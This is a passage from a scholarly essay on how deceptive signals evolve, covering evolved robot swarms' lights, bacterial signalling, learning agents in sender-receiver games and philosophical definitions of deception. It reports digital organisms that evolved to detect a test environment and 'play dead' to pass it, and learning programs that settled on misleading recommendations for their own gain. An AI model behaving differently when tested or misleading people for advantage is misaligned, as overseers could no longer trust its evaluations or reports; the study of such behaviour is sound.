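More closely related robots emitted more light at the food and less at the poison and elsewhere. Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), and populations with more reliable lights performed better (correlation 0.84). Performance increased with relatedness up to 0.75 but did not differ significantly between 0.75 and 1.

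Mitri and colleagues explain this by kin selection, a theory the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for an act that reduces the actor's own fitness can spread if the act helps others who carry the same gene. In its simplest form, the condition is that relatedness times the benefit to others exceeds the loss to the actor. Suppose a robot loses 10 points per trial by shining at the food, and the others gain 25 points between them by finding it sooner. Selection then favours shining if relatedness is above 10/25, or 0.4. In the real populations both numbers varied, because a robot loses more by shining when the others are strongly attracted to blue.

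Relatedness accounts for only about a third of the variation in reliability among the 150 populations (the correlation is 0.58, and 0.58² = 0.34). Some of the rest probably comes from accidents early in a run, like those that left some of the 2007 populations with the poison code.

### Robots that could not see blue light

Reliability and performance were correlated, but good foraging might have made the lights reliable rather than the reverse. Good foragers crowd around food, so even light emitted at random shows where the food is. The number of genomes tested per generation also varied with relatedness, from 100 among clones to 800 among unrelated robots, and this alone might have affected how well the robots foraged.

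As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with robots that were blind to blue light. The robots' use of their lights could still evolve, but no robot could respond to them. The correlation between relatedness and performance fell from 0.64 to 0.12, which was not significant (p = 0.15). Relatedness therefore improved performance mainly through robots seeing each other's lights.

Unrelated robots that could see blue light performed significantly worse than the blind ones, and their lights were less reliable. Mitri and colleagues attribute both differences to selection against revealing the food. Among blind robots, there was no selection against emitting light at the food, so their lights kept revealing its location.

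This explains the difference in reliability but not in performance, because the blind robots gained nothing from the information in the light. As in 2007, some of the robots that could see blue light must have lost points by responding to it.

### Shining often and shining reliably

Biologists can seldom record what an animal perceives, so they often count signals instead. Mitri and colleagues use two examples to show how this can mislead. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely in a nest of siblings than in a mixed nest, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls among relatives. Researchers interpret both as signs of reliable signalling, although signalling decreases in one case and increases in the other. Intense begging takes food from nest-mates, whereas an alarm call helps others.

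How often the robots emitted light overall did not correlate significantly with their relatedness. More frequent light was associated with better performance among clones but worse performance among unrelated robots.

The researchers then tested whether this was because robots lost no points for emitting light, using the variant that deducted 0.04 points for each step a robot's light was on. A robot that shone throughout a trial lost 48 of a possible 1,200 points. The researchers excluded this deduction when comparing how well robots foraged. The table shows how the frequency and reliability of light correlated with performance at each level of relatedness.

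| Relatedness | Frequency, free light | Reliability, free light | Frequency, costly light | Reliability, costly light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | not significant | −0.37 | above 0.41 |
| 0.25 | not significant | above 0.6 | −0.45 | not significant |
| 0.54 | not significant | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
| 0.75 | not significant | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.88 | above 0.6 | above 0.69 | above 0.41 |

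When emitting light carried a penalty, how often robots emitted it became a better guide, probably because selection now removed light that served no purpose. But at the two lowest levels of relatedness, more light was still associated with worse performance.

Depending on its position, a robot can also signal often at the food without its light being a reliable cue for others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand anecdotes co-written by Mitri and Keller among others, describes some competing robots that lit up at the food but drove behind it, where others could not see the light. A count of flashes would record these robots as frequent signallers at the food, but an index based on the receiver's camera would not. The source is a personal communication without figures, so it doesn't show how common the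 behaviour was.

The same passage describes competing robots that signalled at the poison once others had come to treat blue light as a sign of food. The frequencies published in 2009 support only the weaker claim that unrelated robots shone less at the food than at the poison.

### Bacteria that signalled less

Conflicts of interest can also weaken signals in living organisms. Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cells release a small signal molecule. A high concentration indicates that many cells are nearby. Cells respond by making more of the signal and releasing enzymes, some of which digest protein around them. All nearby cells can feed on the digested protein, so a cell that makes no enzyme benefits without using resources to make it.

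The researchers began with a single clone and grew it in a medium where cells needed these enzymes to reach high densities. They divided each evolving line among ten tubes and started each tube with one, two or ten colonies, depending on the treatment. After 24 hours they pooled the tubes and picked new colonies to start the next round, so tubes with more growth supplied more colonies. A clone alone in its tube therefore had to signal and make enzyme to do well, while a clone among nine others could live off their enzymes. The experiment ran for 20 rounds, or about 120 generations, with five lines per treatment.

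Compared with their ancestor, the lines with ten founders evolved to produce less signal and less enzyme, and those with one founder evolved to produce more of both. Lines with two founders did not change significantly. The increase in the single-founder lines suggests that signalling was not a disadvantage everywhere. If it had been, it would have declined in all the lines, only faster in those with ten founders, because more founders also mean a larger effective population, in which selection works more efficiently.

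The low-relatedness lines also responded less to the signal, so conflict weakened both signalling and response but did not lead to false signals. An earlier theory had predicted that at intermediate relatedness some cells would "coerce" others, releasing little enzyme themselves but producing extra signal to make the others release more. Such a cell would be the closest bacterial equivalent of a robot that lures competitors away.

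Coercing other cells would have given a strain an advantage. A mutant that neither produced nor responded to the signal outgrew normal cells in a mixed culture, and its advantage increased when Popat and colleagues added synthetic signal. But no coercing strain evolved. They suggest this is because taking up the signal stimulates both the response and further signal production, so a cell cannot easily evolve to signal more and respond less.

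The robots differ from the bacteria in that a mutation can change where the light shines without changing the response to it, which made the 2007 mismatch possible. The bacteria, unlike the robots, also started with a working signal, so their evolution shows how conflict can break down honest communication rather than how false signals originate.

In another treatment, the researchers added synthetic signal to lines with one founder per tube. The signal's concentration no longer reflected the number of cells, and the lines evolved to produce less signal of their own. Unreliable information can therefore weaken signalling even among close relatives.

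Two models of other organisms suggest that receivers, or the disadvantages of signalling, can keep false signals rare. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* considers plants that can warn their neighbours of an attack. A false alarm can benefit a plant because its competitors waste resources on defence. But selection then favours neighbours that ignore alarms, so false alarms disappear. Researchers have neither observed nor looked for such false alarms in nature.

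In *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, simulated microbes could evolve to fake the signal of a cooperator. These "liars" appeared only when signaling and responding reduced fitness very little, and even then they were extremely rare. This result depends partly on the model's design, because emitting the basic signal reduces the fitness of liars but not of cooperators.

### Senders and receivers that learn

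In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that have brought it more reward. Researchers can use this to study signals that, unlike the robots' light signals, change within an individual's lifetime.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to show how signals can stay honest. A donor has water that a beneficiary may need. If the donor gives the water away, its chance of survival falls from 1 to U. The beneficiary survives if it gets the water. Without water, it dies if thirsty and otherwise survives with probability V. The beneficiary can signal before the donor decides, but signalling lowers its own chance of survival. Each player's reward is its own survival plus r times the other's.

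The researchers had pairs of programs play 500 rounds and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of values. The beneficiary could stay silent, send a weak signal with a penalty of 0.25 or send a strong one with a penalty of 0.75. Under the best learning settings, silence was the most common strategy for all three combinations, in 83.3%, 46.1% and 82.4% of runs. When r was 0.5 and giving was very dangerous (U = 0.2), 97.1% of donors learned to keep the water. When r was 0.8 and giving was fairly safe (U = 0.9), 94.6% learned to give it without a request.

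Neither honest nor dishonest signalling became the usual outcome. Take the second case, with V = 0.1 and a beneficiary that is not thirsty. If the donor always gives, staying silent earns 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, while a weak false signal earns 1.47. If the donor gave only on request, the false signal would still earn 1.47, but silence would earn only 0.9. False requests would therefore be advantageous if donors relied on requests, but donors mostly did not learn to do so.

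However, the design makes this a poor test of honesty. In any one run, the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so a signal could not help the donor tell the two states apart. Some never-thirsty beneficiaries learned to signal, but they would have earned more by staying silent against the same donor behaviour, so these false signals look like imperfect learning.

False signals benefited the sender in an experiment reported in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026). A program in the role of a professor recommends students to a recruiter. One student in three is strong. The professor gains a point whenever the recruiter hires a student. The recruiter gains a point for hiring a strong student and loses one for hiring a weak one. With honest recommendations, the professor and the recruiter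 would each average a third of a point per student.

The professor often settled on recommending every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. Out of 100 students, that is about 33 strong and 30 weak ones, so a recommended student is strong about 53% of the time, and hiring one is still just worth it for the recruiter. If the professor recommended more than half of the weak students, the recruiter would do better to hire nobody. The learned rewards averaged 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter.

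The professor's other common policy was to recommend no strong students and 55% of the weak ones, so the recruiter should hire those without a recommendation. This reverses the signal's meaning, as in the robots' food and poison codes, but leaves it equally informative. Unlike the robots, whose responses could change only over generations, the recruiter could observe the professor's policy before deciding.

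What happens when interests are completely opposed? Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, analysed a game in which a sender sees a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver believes or disbelieves the report. The sender wins if the receiver gets the coin wrong, and the receiver wins otherwise. If x is the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers, then in a very large population

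dx/dt = a·x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −b·y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the payoffs. Liars increase as long as more than half of the receivers believe, and believers decrease as long as more than half of the senders lie. The population cycles endlessly around the point where both shares are one half, at which a report gives no information about the coin.

Universal lying is unstable because receivers can assume the opposite of every report. In finite populations the cycles eventually end because chance eliminates one strategy in each role, which can leave every sender lying and every receiver believing. But Vieira and Fontanari built lying into the game and gave senders no way to stay silent, whereas the unrelated robots could turn off their lights, and most of them did so at the food.

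### Shared interests are not always enough

Conflict can weaken honest signals, and shared interests can produce them. In the later experiment by Wischmann and colleagues, all 20 populations of clones evolved a light that marked the food. But shared interests aren't enough, because a signal must also provide information that receivers lack.

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots with identical genomes and a joint score. Each robot could detect food only when standing on it, and could emit a simple signal whose direction the other could sense. When the robots also had a compass pointing to the food, they evolved to stop signalling. Without the compass, the robots evolved a signal that marked the food in one run, no signal in another, and in a third a "beacon" that was on almost all the time away from the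 food and somewhat less often on it. The three strategies scored about equally.

In three more runs in a larger arena, the same strategies appeared but their scores diverged. Robots that marked the food spent 55% of their time on it, silent robots 39% and beacon robots 23%. The beacon robots did worse than silent ones even though their interests were identical, so a poor signal alone is not evidence of conflict. Selection may have been unable to remove the beacon because the robots had come to depend on it. When Montes-Gonzalez disabled the beacon robots' signal, their time on the food fell to 8%. The experiment had only one run with the compass and three in each arena without it, too few to show how often each strategy evolves.

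### Digital organisms that "played dead"

In one anecdote that Lehman and colleagues collected, the conflict was with the experimenter's test. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. An organism could run its code faster, and so replicate faster, by performing certain tasks. To keep these gains in speed from interfering with the study, Ofria's system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

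Replication rates at first stayed constant, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they did not appear to replicate at all, then replicated quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This only partly solved the problem, because some organisms now performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and could then benefit from the task in the main environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

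"Playing dead" describes the first behaviour fairly well, but the second less well, because it involved no response to the test. Neither was a signal in the biological sense, because the test program had not evolved to respond to the organisms, so "concealment" is a better description of both. The account gives no figures for how many organisms or populations evolved either behaviour.

### What receivers can see

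Conflict between sender and receiver is therefore more likely to make a signal less informative than to produce a stable false one. False signals last only if receivers still gain on average by responding, as the recruiter did, or cannot change their response.

None of this requires a sender to represent what a receiver believes, even when its signals depend on what the receiver can see. In a second experiment by Sreenivas and Larson, an adviser that could see a whole grid directed a receiver that was looking for apples, while the adviser increasingly preferred diamonds. When the receiver could see only the neighbouring squares, the adviser usually learned to recommend whatever served its own interests. When the receiver could see about half the grid, and could do better alone, the adviser gave more useful advice unless their interests diverged too far.

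A person who did this might be reasoning about what the receiver knew, but the adviser only chose among a few fixed policies by how much reward each had brought in the past.

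## Deception as a misleading signal that pays the sender

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* eat males of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photuris* female notices a *Photinus* male, she may lure him in by copying the flashes of a *Photinus* female. Most people would say that she deceives him, but she does not meet the traditional philosophical definition of deception, which requires her to intend that he have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis point out that an animal as simple as a firefly probably has no intentions about beliefs and has just evolved to mislead its prey.

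Many biologists who study such cases therefore leave intention out of the definition. Searcy and Nowicki note that intentions and beliefs are very hard to measure in animals, and argue that mental states make no difference to the evolutionary question. The caller gains as much from a false alarm, and the animal that flees loses as much, whether or not the caller can form an intention. Researchers call deception in this sense functional deception. Since it requires no mind, the term could apply to the robots. Fallis and Lewis mention in a note that we might want to speak of deceiving simple machines as well as living creatures.

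### The biologists' definition

Searcy and Nowicki define deception as a case in which a receiver registers a signal, Y, and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. For example, an animal gives an alarm call when there is no predator. The others flee, as would be appropriate if there were one, and the caller eats the food they abandon. If the caller had mistaken a falling branch for a hawk and gained nothing, the call would be an error. An earlier definition by the psychologist Robert Mitchell did not require the signaller to benefit, so it could not separate the two cases.

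"Benefit" here means more copies of the signaller's genes in later generations, so observers need not judge what is good for an animal. They can also work out what a signal means to a receiver without knowing its thoughts. An alarm call means "predator" because callers usually give it when there is a predator and the animals that hear it flee. False alarms therefore work only if callers also give true ones. Receivers should respond to a signal only if they do better on average by using it than by ignoring it. Biologists call a signal that meets this standard "honest on average".

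The mismatch reported in 2007 fits much of this definition. Most populations of unrelated robots approached blue light, which is appropriate if the light means food, but the lights tended to be on away from food. It is less certain that the light meant food, because Floreano and colleagues did not report how well it predicted the food's direction. If responding to the lights caused the 4.7% loss in colony scores, robots would have done better on average to ignore them. It is also unknown whether the senders benefited.

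Mitri instead calls a signal deceptive if its receivers do worse than if they had not perceived it. The examples include great tits that give false alarms to clear a crowded food source, and ravens that mislead other ravens into searching empty caches. The robots' lights in the 2007 experiments were deceptive on average by this test, although Mitri elsewhere denies that the robots evolved to deceive each other. The test cannot distinguish deception from error, because it ignores whether the sender gains.

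### Measuring information in bits

Blue light was only loosely associated with food, so it helps to measure how much a light changes the probability of food. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed such a measure in 2010, using sender-receiver games, which the philosopher David Lewis (not Fallis's co-author) introduced in 1969. In these games, a sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the act, and if their interests differ, the sender may gain by misdirecting the receiver.

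A signal carries information about a state if receiving it changes the probability of that state. Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, gives Skyrms's measure, which is equivalent to

information in signal M about state S = log₂ [P(S given M) / P(S)]

The result, in bits, is +1 if the signal doubles the probability of the state, −1 if the signal halves it and 0 if the probability stays the same. The probabilities reflect how often signals and states occur together, so the receiver need not have beliefs. Skyrms applies the measure to bacteria, and we can apply it to robots in the same way.

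In the example that illustrated the information index, each quarter of a robot's view has a 25% chance of containing the food before the robot sees any blue light. After it sees the light, the chance is 52% for the brightest quarter and 16% for each of the others. When the food is in the brightest quarter, the light carries log₂(0.52/0.25) = +1.06 bits about the food's actual location. When the food is elsewhere, the light lowers the probability of its actual location from 25% to 16%, and so carries log₂(0.16/0.25) = −0.64 bits about it.

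The average is 0.52 × 1.06 − 0.48 × 0.64 = +0.24 bits. This is the information index in other units, since 0.24 is 12% of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four quarters. A robot that uses blue light is therefore better informed on average, even though individual lights can mislead it and the brightest quarter is the wrong one nearly half the time.

A false light can mislead only because other lights are true. Suppose more robots turn off their lights at the food, until the brightest quarter contains it 35% of the time and each of the others about 22%. A false light then carries only −0.21 bits about the food's location. If each quarter contains the food 25% of the time, light carries no information about its location and cannot mislead. So as robots hide the food more completely, a larger share of the remaining lights is false, but each false light misleads less.

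Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. Misinformation is deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits while the receiver is harmed. To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the actual state.

### When a signal misleads

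Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but they object to his tests for whether a signal misleads and whether it benefits the sender. His test for misleading signals would count even turning over an empty cup in Fallis and Lewis's shell game as misinformation, because it makes a wrong cup more probable.

They also show that two pieces of "misinformation" can add up to an improvement. Suppose the ball is under cup 1, and evidence changes the probabilities of the three cups from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This evidence counts as misleading because it makes cup 2 more probable. Further evidence that changes the probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) also counts as misleading because it makes cup 3 more probable. Yet together the two steps make the right cup more probable and both wrong cups less probable.

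The same problem affects a game that Skyrms uses to discuss deception. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species whose females signal their type to males, who then choose where to mate. In each cell of the table, the female's payoff comes first and the male's second.

| Type of female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
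| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the three types are equally common, and terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal. A male that receives it knows only that the female is not aquatic, so he chooses the beach. Either type of female then gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms counts this as deception. He used a modified version of the game, in which every signal works this way, to argue that universal deception is possible, contrary to Immanuel Kant. But the signal only rules out a false possibility, like the empty cup. The females withhold information, but the males are still better informed than before.

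Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but the proposed measures usually give the same result. The false light in the robot example is misleading by all three common measures, since 16% on the right quarter and 52% on a wrong one is less accurate than 25% on each.

This test can separate what a light indicates from how robots respond to it. Suppose so many lights were away from the food that the brightest quarter contained it only 10% of the time, and each of the other quarters 30%. A light away from the food would then raise the probability of the food's actual location from 25% to 30%, so robots that approached the light would be responding wrongly to an informative signal. The 2007 finding that robots approached lights that tended to be far from the food is compatible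 with this. Crowding at the food makes it more likely that blue light still predicted food to some extent, but showing this for the 2007 populations would require a measurement like the one in the 2009 experiment, along with the direction of the association.

### When the sender benefits

Fallis and Lewis criticise Skyrms's test of benefit using a game with only terrestrial and amphibious females, again equally common. Terrestrial females get 12 on land or on the beach and nothing in water. Amphibious females get 12 on the beach, 4 on land and nothing in water. Males get 10 for choosing land with a terrestrial female or water with an amphibious one, 6 for choosing the beach with either, and nothing otherwise.

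We can call the three signals "land", "water" and "neutral". Terrestrial females send "land" three quarters of the time and "neutral" otherwise. Amphibious females send "land" three eighths of the time, "water" three eighths and "neutral" a quarter. The male's best response is to go to land when he receives "land", to water when he receives "water" and to the beach when he receives "neutral".

When an amphibious female sends "land", she misleads the male, because the signal lowers the probability that she is amphibious from a half to a third. She gets 4 instead of the nothing she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets nothing instead of 10, so this counts as deception on Skyrms's analysis. But she could have got 12 by sending "neutral", which misleads nobody because both types send it equally often. The 4 she gets is also below the 4.5 that amphibious females average across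 their signals, so selection would make "land" rarer among them, and the misleading signal might be just a mistake.

The females' strategy as a whole earns them about 8.3 on average. Whether that is an improvement depends on what they did before. Always revealing their type would have earned them 6, so they would have had a reason to start misleading males, but always sending the same signal would have earned them 12.

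The robots' lights raise the same problem. If a robot away from the food draws a competitor towards itself, it probably does better than if the competitor had known where the food was and taken up space there. But a robot that stays dark also avoids telling competitors where the food is. Almost any behaviour looks beneficial compared with full disclosure, so to show that luring benefits a robot, one has to compare shining with staying dark.

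Fallis and Lewis require that a misleading signal benefit the sender in a way that explains why senders send it, so that it is not an accident. They do not offer a finished definition of deception. The benefit could explain the signal because neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone (an equilibrium), or because selection is making the signal more common. They do not require the receiver to lose anything, since people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment, and since the receiver's loss does not explain why the sender sends the signal. On this view, the 4.7% loss in 2007 is neither necessary for deception nor evidence of a benefit to the sender.

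One of their examples of genuine deception uses the game with three types of female. Terrestrial females send signal A seven ninths of the time and signal B two ninths of the time, and amphibious females do the reverse. When an amphibious female sends A, the male's estimate of the probability that she is amphibious falls from a third to two ninths, and he thinks she is probably terrestrial. He chooses the beach and she gets a payoff of 10. Neither the male nor the female can do better by changing strategy alone.

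But she would also have got 10 by sending B, or if both types had always sent the same signal. The misleading signal gives her the same payoff as these alternatives, so the example is open to a milder form of their own objection to Skyrms. They reply that many of the game's equilibria involve misleading signals, so it is no great accident if a population reaches one.

Another of their examples does give the sender a clear advantage, though only for a time. This game has different payoffs and only two signals, one sent by terrestrial females and the other by amphibious and aquatic females. An amphibious female gets 2 by sending the shared signal and 5 by sending the terrestrial one, so selection favours false "terrestrial" signals. When two sevenths of amphibious females send them, a male that receives one assigns a probability of seven ninths to the female being terrestrial. The false signals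 mislead him and are still becoming more common. Eventually all amphibious females send the terrestrial signal. A female that sends it is then equally likely to be either type, so the signal no longer misleads anyone.

### The firefly reconsidered

Fallis and Lewis reach the same conclusion about the firefly. In an example with invented numbers, a *Photinus* male is equally likely to be near a *Photinus* female, a *Photuris* female or neither. Every *Photinus* female flashes the mating signal, but at first only one *Photuris* female in ten copies it. A flash then comes from a *Photuris* female about 9% of the time. When she is the one flashing, the signal misleads the male because it lowers the probability that she is there from 33% to 9%.

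Now suppose all *Photuris* females copy the flash. A male that sees it is equally likely to meet either kind of female. The flash raises the probability that a *Photuris* female is present from 33% to 50% and, as in the empty cup example, rules out only the possibility that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis admit that the mimicry seems deceptive, but conclude that at equilibrium it is merely sneaky. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes such mimicry as "priced in" and asks whether a lie is still a lie if everyone knows about it.

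This verdict would not apply to the robots' false lights as long as blue light still predicted food. The firefly's flash does not change the odds of mate versus predator, because both send it equally often. But in the example in bits, the light makes the food's actual location less probable whenever the food is not in the brightest quarter, even if the receiver has fully adapted to how often that happens.

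The verdict on mimicry is hard to accept, and Fallis and Lewis later changed it. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021) offers a new account of a signal's propositional content, which is what the signal represents as being the case. On this account, the mimic does mislead and deceive the male, even though he correctly learns that the flash comes from either a mate or a mimic. Deception then depends on whether the signal's content is false as well as on the probabilities.

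*Propositional content in signalling systems* proposes that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which different states have different signals. Content can therefore differ from the information the signal currently carries, so a firefly's flash could mean "*Photinus* female" however many predators copied it. This is hard to apply to the 2007 robots because it is unclear which equilibrium is nearest. They shone away from the food, as robots with the poison code did, but approached blue light, as robots with the food code did. The light was false away from the food if it meant "food", and false almost everywhere except at the poison if it meant "poison", though in that case a robot that avoided the light would lose little.

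### Judging the whole exchange

Martínez accepts that misleading the receiver and benefiting the sender are an important part of deception, but denies that they show manipulation. The sender and receiver jointly maintain a channel that links states to acts, and what matters to each is how well the whole channel serves them.

In the game with three types of female, the best arrangement for females gives them 10 on average and males 8.67. The best one for males gives them 10 and females 4.67. A compromise halfway between these gives females an average of 7.33 and males 9.33. One way to achieve it is to have a signal for each place. Terrestrial females send the beach signal 70% of the time and the land signal otherwise, amphibious females send the beach signal 30% of the time and the water signal otherwise, and aquatic females always send the water signal.

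When an amphibious female sends the beach signal, the probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%, and she gets a payoff of 10 instead of 2. The signal is therefore deceptive under Skyrms's analysis, and Martínez calculates that it is also misleading on the measures of accuracy that Fallis and Lewis discuss. Yet it is part of an arrangement that a neutral designer might have chosen as fair to both sides.

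If the females could send no signals, they would average only 4 and the males 6.67, so both gain from the compromise. The 2007 robots did not gain from their lights. Their colony average was lower with lights than without, and because each robot was both a sender and a receiver, that average reflects how well the whole exchange served them. Martínez's argument is a good reason not to infer exploitation from a single false light, but it does not make these lights look cooperative.

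McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, argues instead that a definition of deception must take the sender's population into account. Fallis and Lewis explain that, on this proposal, a sender misuses a signal if, when the signal comes from that sender rather than an average one, the actual state is more probable and some other state is less probable. Misuse is deceptive if the sender benefits.

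Suppose half of all the lights in the arena are at the food, but one robot shines only away from it. That robot's light never indicates food, whereas an average light does half the time, so by this definition the robot misuses the signal whenever it shines. The definition suits a varied population like the one in 2009, in which most robots never shone near the food but others often did. If all the robots behaved alike, none could misuse the signal, even if their lights often misled others.

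The definition would also count a robot that shone only at the food as misusing the signal, because it would differ from the average, even though its light would be more informative than its neighbours'. Fallis and Lewis make this objection with an abstract example. The benefit condition would probably keep this robot from counting as deceptive, because its light attracts competitors, but an unusually honest sender might benefit in other cases.

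In the doctoral dissertation *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter applied the definition to begging chicks and bluffing mantis shrimps (stomatopods), and argued that it allows universal deception at equilibrium. Given the conditions above, the senders in such a population would have to differ from one another.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith instead calls a use of a signal deceptive if it would undermine the receivers' response by becoming more common. Lighting up away from the food seems to fit, since doing so more often would give robots less reason to approach blue light, and attraction did weaken over the last 200 generations in the 2007 study. But Fallis and Lewis point out that an informative use can have the same effect. In their example with signals A and B, if amphibious females sent B more than eight ninths of the time, males would stop choosing the beach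 in response, although B correctly indicates that the female is probably amphibious.

### Did shining away from the food benefit a robot?

Searcy and Nowicki, Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and McWhirter all require a deceptive signal to benefit its sender, but the robot experiments did not measure this benefit. The 4.7% loss shows how all the lights together affected the average robot, whereas selection acted on differences between individual robots. A robot benefited from shining away from the food only if it scored more than it would have by staying dark there, with its neighbours' lights unchanged. The lights could have lowered the average score whether or not individual robots benefited in this way.

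Floreano and colleagues also used two measures of behaviour, but neither involves the sender's gain. In 2009, Mitri and colleagues estimated selection only on light near the food, which doesn't show whether emitting light elsewhere benefited the sender.

The gain from luring may be small. A robot that stays dark at the food protects its own place there, while one that shines elsewhere has no place to protect yet. If it draws a competitor away, the robots already feeding benefit at once, and they are unrelated to it. The robot itself benefits only if it later reaches the food and finds more room there, and in the meantime the competitor may get in its way. But the food has room for only eight of the ten robots, so removing even one competitor could sometimes determine whether the robot feeds or waits.

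A simulation could settle the matter. Researchers could take evolved groups, keep the lights of a random half of the robots in each group off whenever they were away from the food, without changing anything else, and compare the two halves' scores. If the robots that could still shine away from the food scored more, and their lights misled others, the lights would be deceptive on Fallis and Lewis's view. If the two halves scored the same, the lights might be left over from the random flashing of the first generations.

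The researchers would need to repeat the test at several points in the run, because luring could have been beneficial early on, when robots were strongly attracted to blue light, but no longer beneficial by generation 500.

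## Deception as a behaviour whose function is to mislead

Most of the definitions in the last section depend on whether the sender benefits, which nobody has measured for robots that shone away from the food. Artiga and Paternotte instead define a trait as deceptive, roughly, if it misinforms others and exists because it does so. This definition suits the robots because researchers can rerun their evolution with one condition changed and see which traits still appear.

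### Function as the reason a trait exists

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On the etiological theory of function, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. For living things, this is the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait, and for tools it is usually what the designer intended. A screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody ever uses it, because somebody made it for that purpose.

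Artiga and Paternotte use "function" in this sense in their definition, mentioned earlier in connection with hiding the food. They also require that the trait actually misinform someone, because "deceive", like "convince", implies success.

Defining deception by its function separates it from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A monkey that calls by mistake misinforms the group just as much. But monkeys have alarm calls because the calls were true often enough in the past, so the function of a mistaken call is not to misinform. The calls at contested food are deceptive only if monkeys give them there because such calls made others flee in the past, or because the caller intends to mislead.

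A new behaviour therefore cannot be deceptive unless someone intends it to be. If a mutation suddenly made part of a population misuse a signal, this could immediately count as deception under McWhirter's definition. Artiga and Paternotte consider it closer to a collective error, because the effect on receivers did not cause the misuse to spread. By the same reasoning, a first-generation robot whose random genome made it shine only far from the food deceived nobody, even if it misled a neighbour and gained from doing so.

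Artiga and Paternotte use Godfrey-Smith's theory that the function of a trait is whatever explains why it has recently been maintained. They use it to answer a possible objection, that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function because deceivers and their victims keep adapting to one another. On this theory, a trait can also lose its function. If the robots' lights lured competitors in generation 50 but selection stopped favouring this long before generation 500, luring would no longer be their function by generation 500.

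### Why benefit and harm drop out

Artiga and Paternotte leave the sender's benefit and the receiver's harm out of the definition because people can deceive without either. Many white lies help the person who hears them, and in an experiment they cite, some people told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. The victim's loss can also be hard to establish in animals. After the chimpanzee Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, he limped only when Nikkie was around. If Nikkie held back because of the limp, Yeroen deceived him, whether or not Nikkie lost anything.

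Artiga and Paternotte found no animal that deceives to its own detriment, so they invented hypothetical cases. In one, a few members of a species become able to detect an elusive predator and warn the others with an existing alarm call for a different predator. The others respond with the wrong escape behaviour for the predator that is present, but this is still better than staying. Calling makes the caller easier to spot, but the behaviour could still spread if it saved enough relatives. Artiga and Paternotte acknowledge the obvious objection that the call may simply have come to mean that one of the two predators is near.

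Benefit is still useful as evidence of deception. Deceivers tend to gain, because a trait usually spreads by helping its bearer, and their victims tend to lose, because false information usually leads to worse decisions. The link between deceiving and gaining is stronger for unrelated robots under individual selection, because a light that lowered its bearer's score could not spread by helping relatives. If the lights' function was to lure other robots, robots that lured must at some stage have scored better than robots that did not.

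### Ambiguous calls and false representations

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, agrees that deception need not harm the receiver, and gives a real example. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, give a "purr call" when they feed their nestlings, which learn to associate the call with food. After the young leave the nest, adults also give the call when they have no food, including in the minutes after an alarm. The call misleads the fledglings about food, but it draws them towards the adult and away from the predator, which may save their lives.

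But Birch objects that Artiga and Paternotte's account counts too many signals as deceptive, because they do not define misinformation. Suppose a species has a single call for hawks and leopards. Each predator is present 10% of the time, never both at once, and the animals call whenever they see either. A call therefore raises the probability of each from 10% to 50%. If the predator is a hawk, the call has also made a leopard more probable, which counts as misinformation on Skyrms's test. The call's function may well be to make receivers expect either predator. The call would then be deceptive on their account, although the caller has given the best warning it can with one call.

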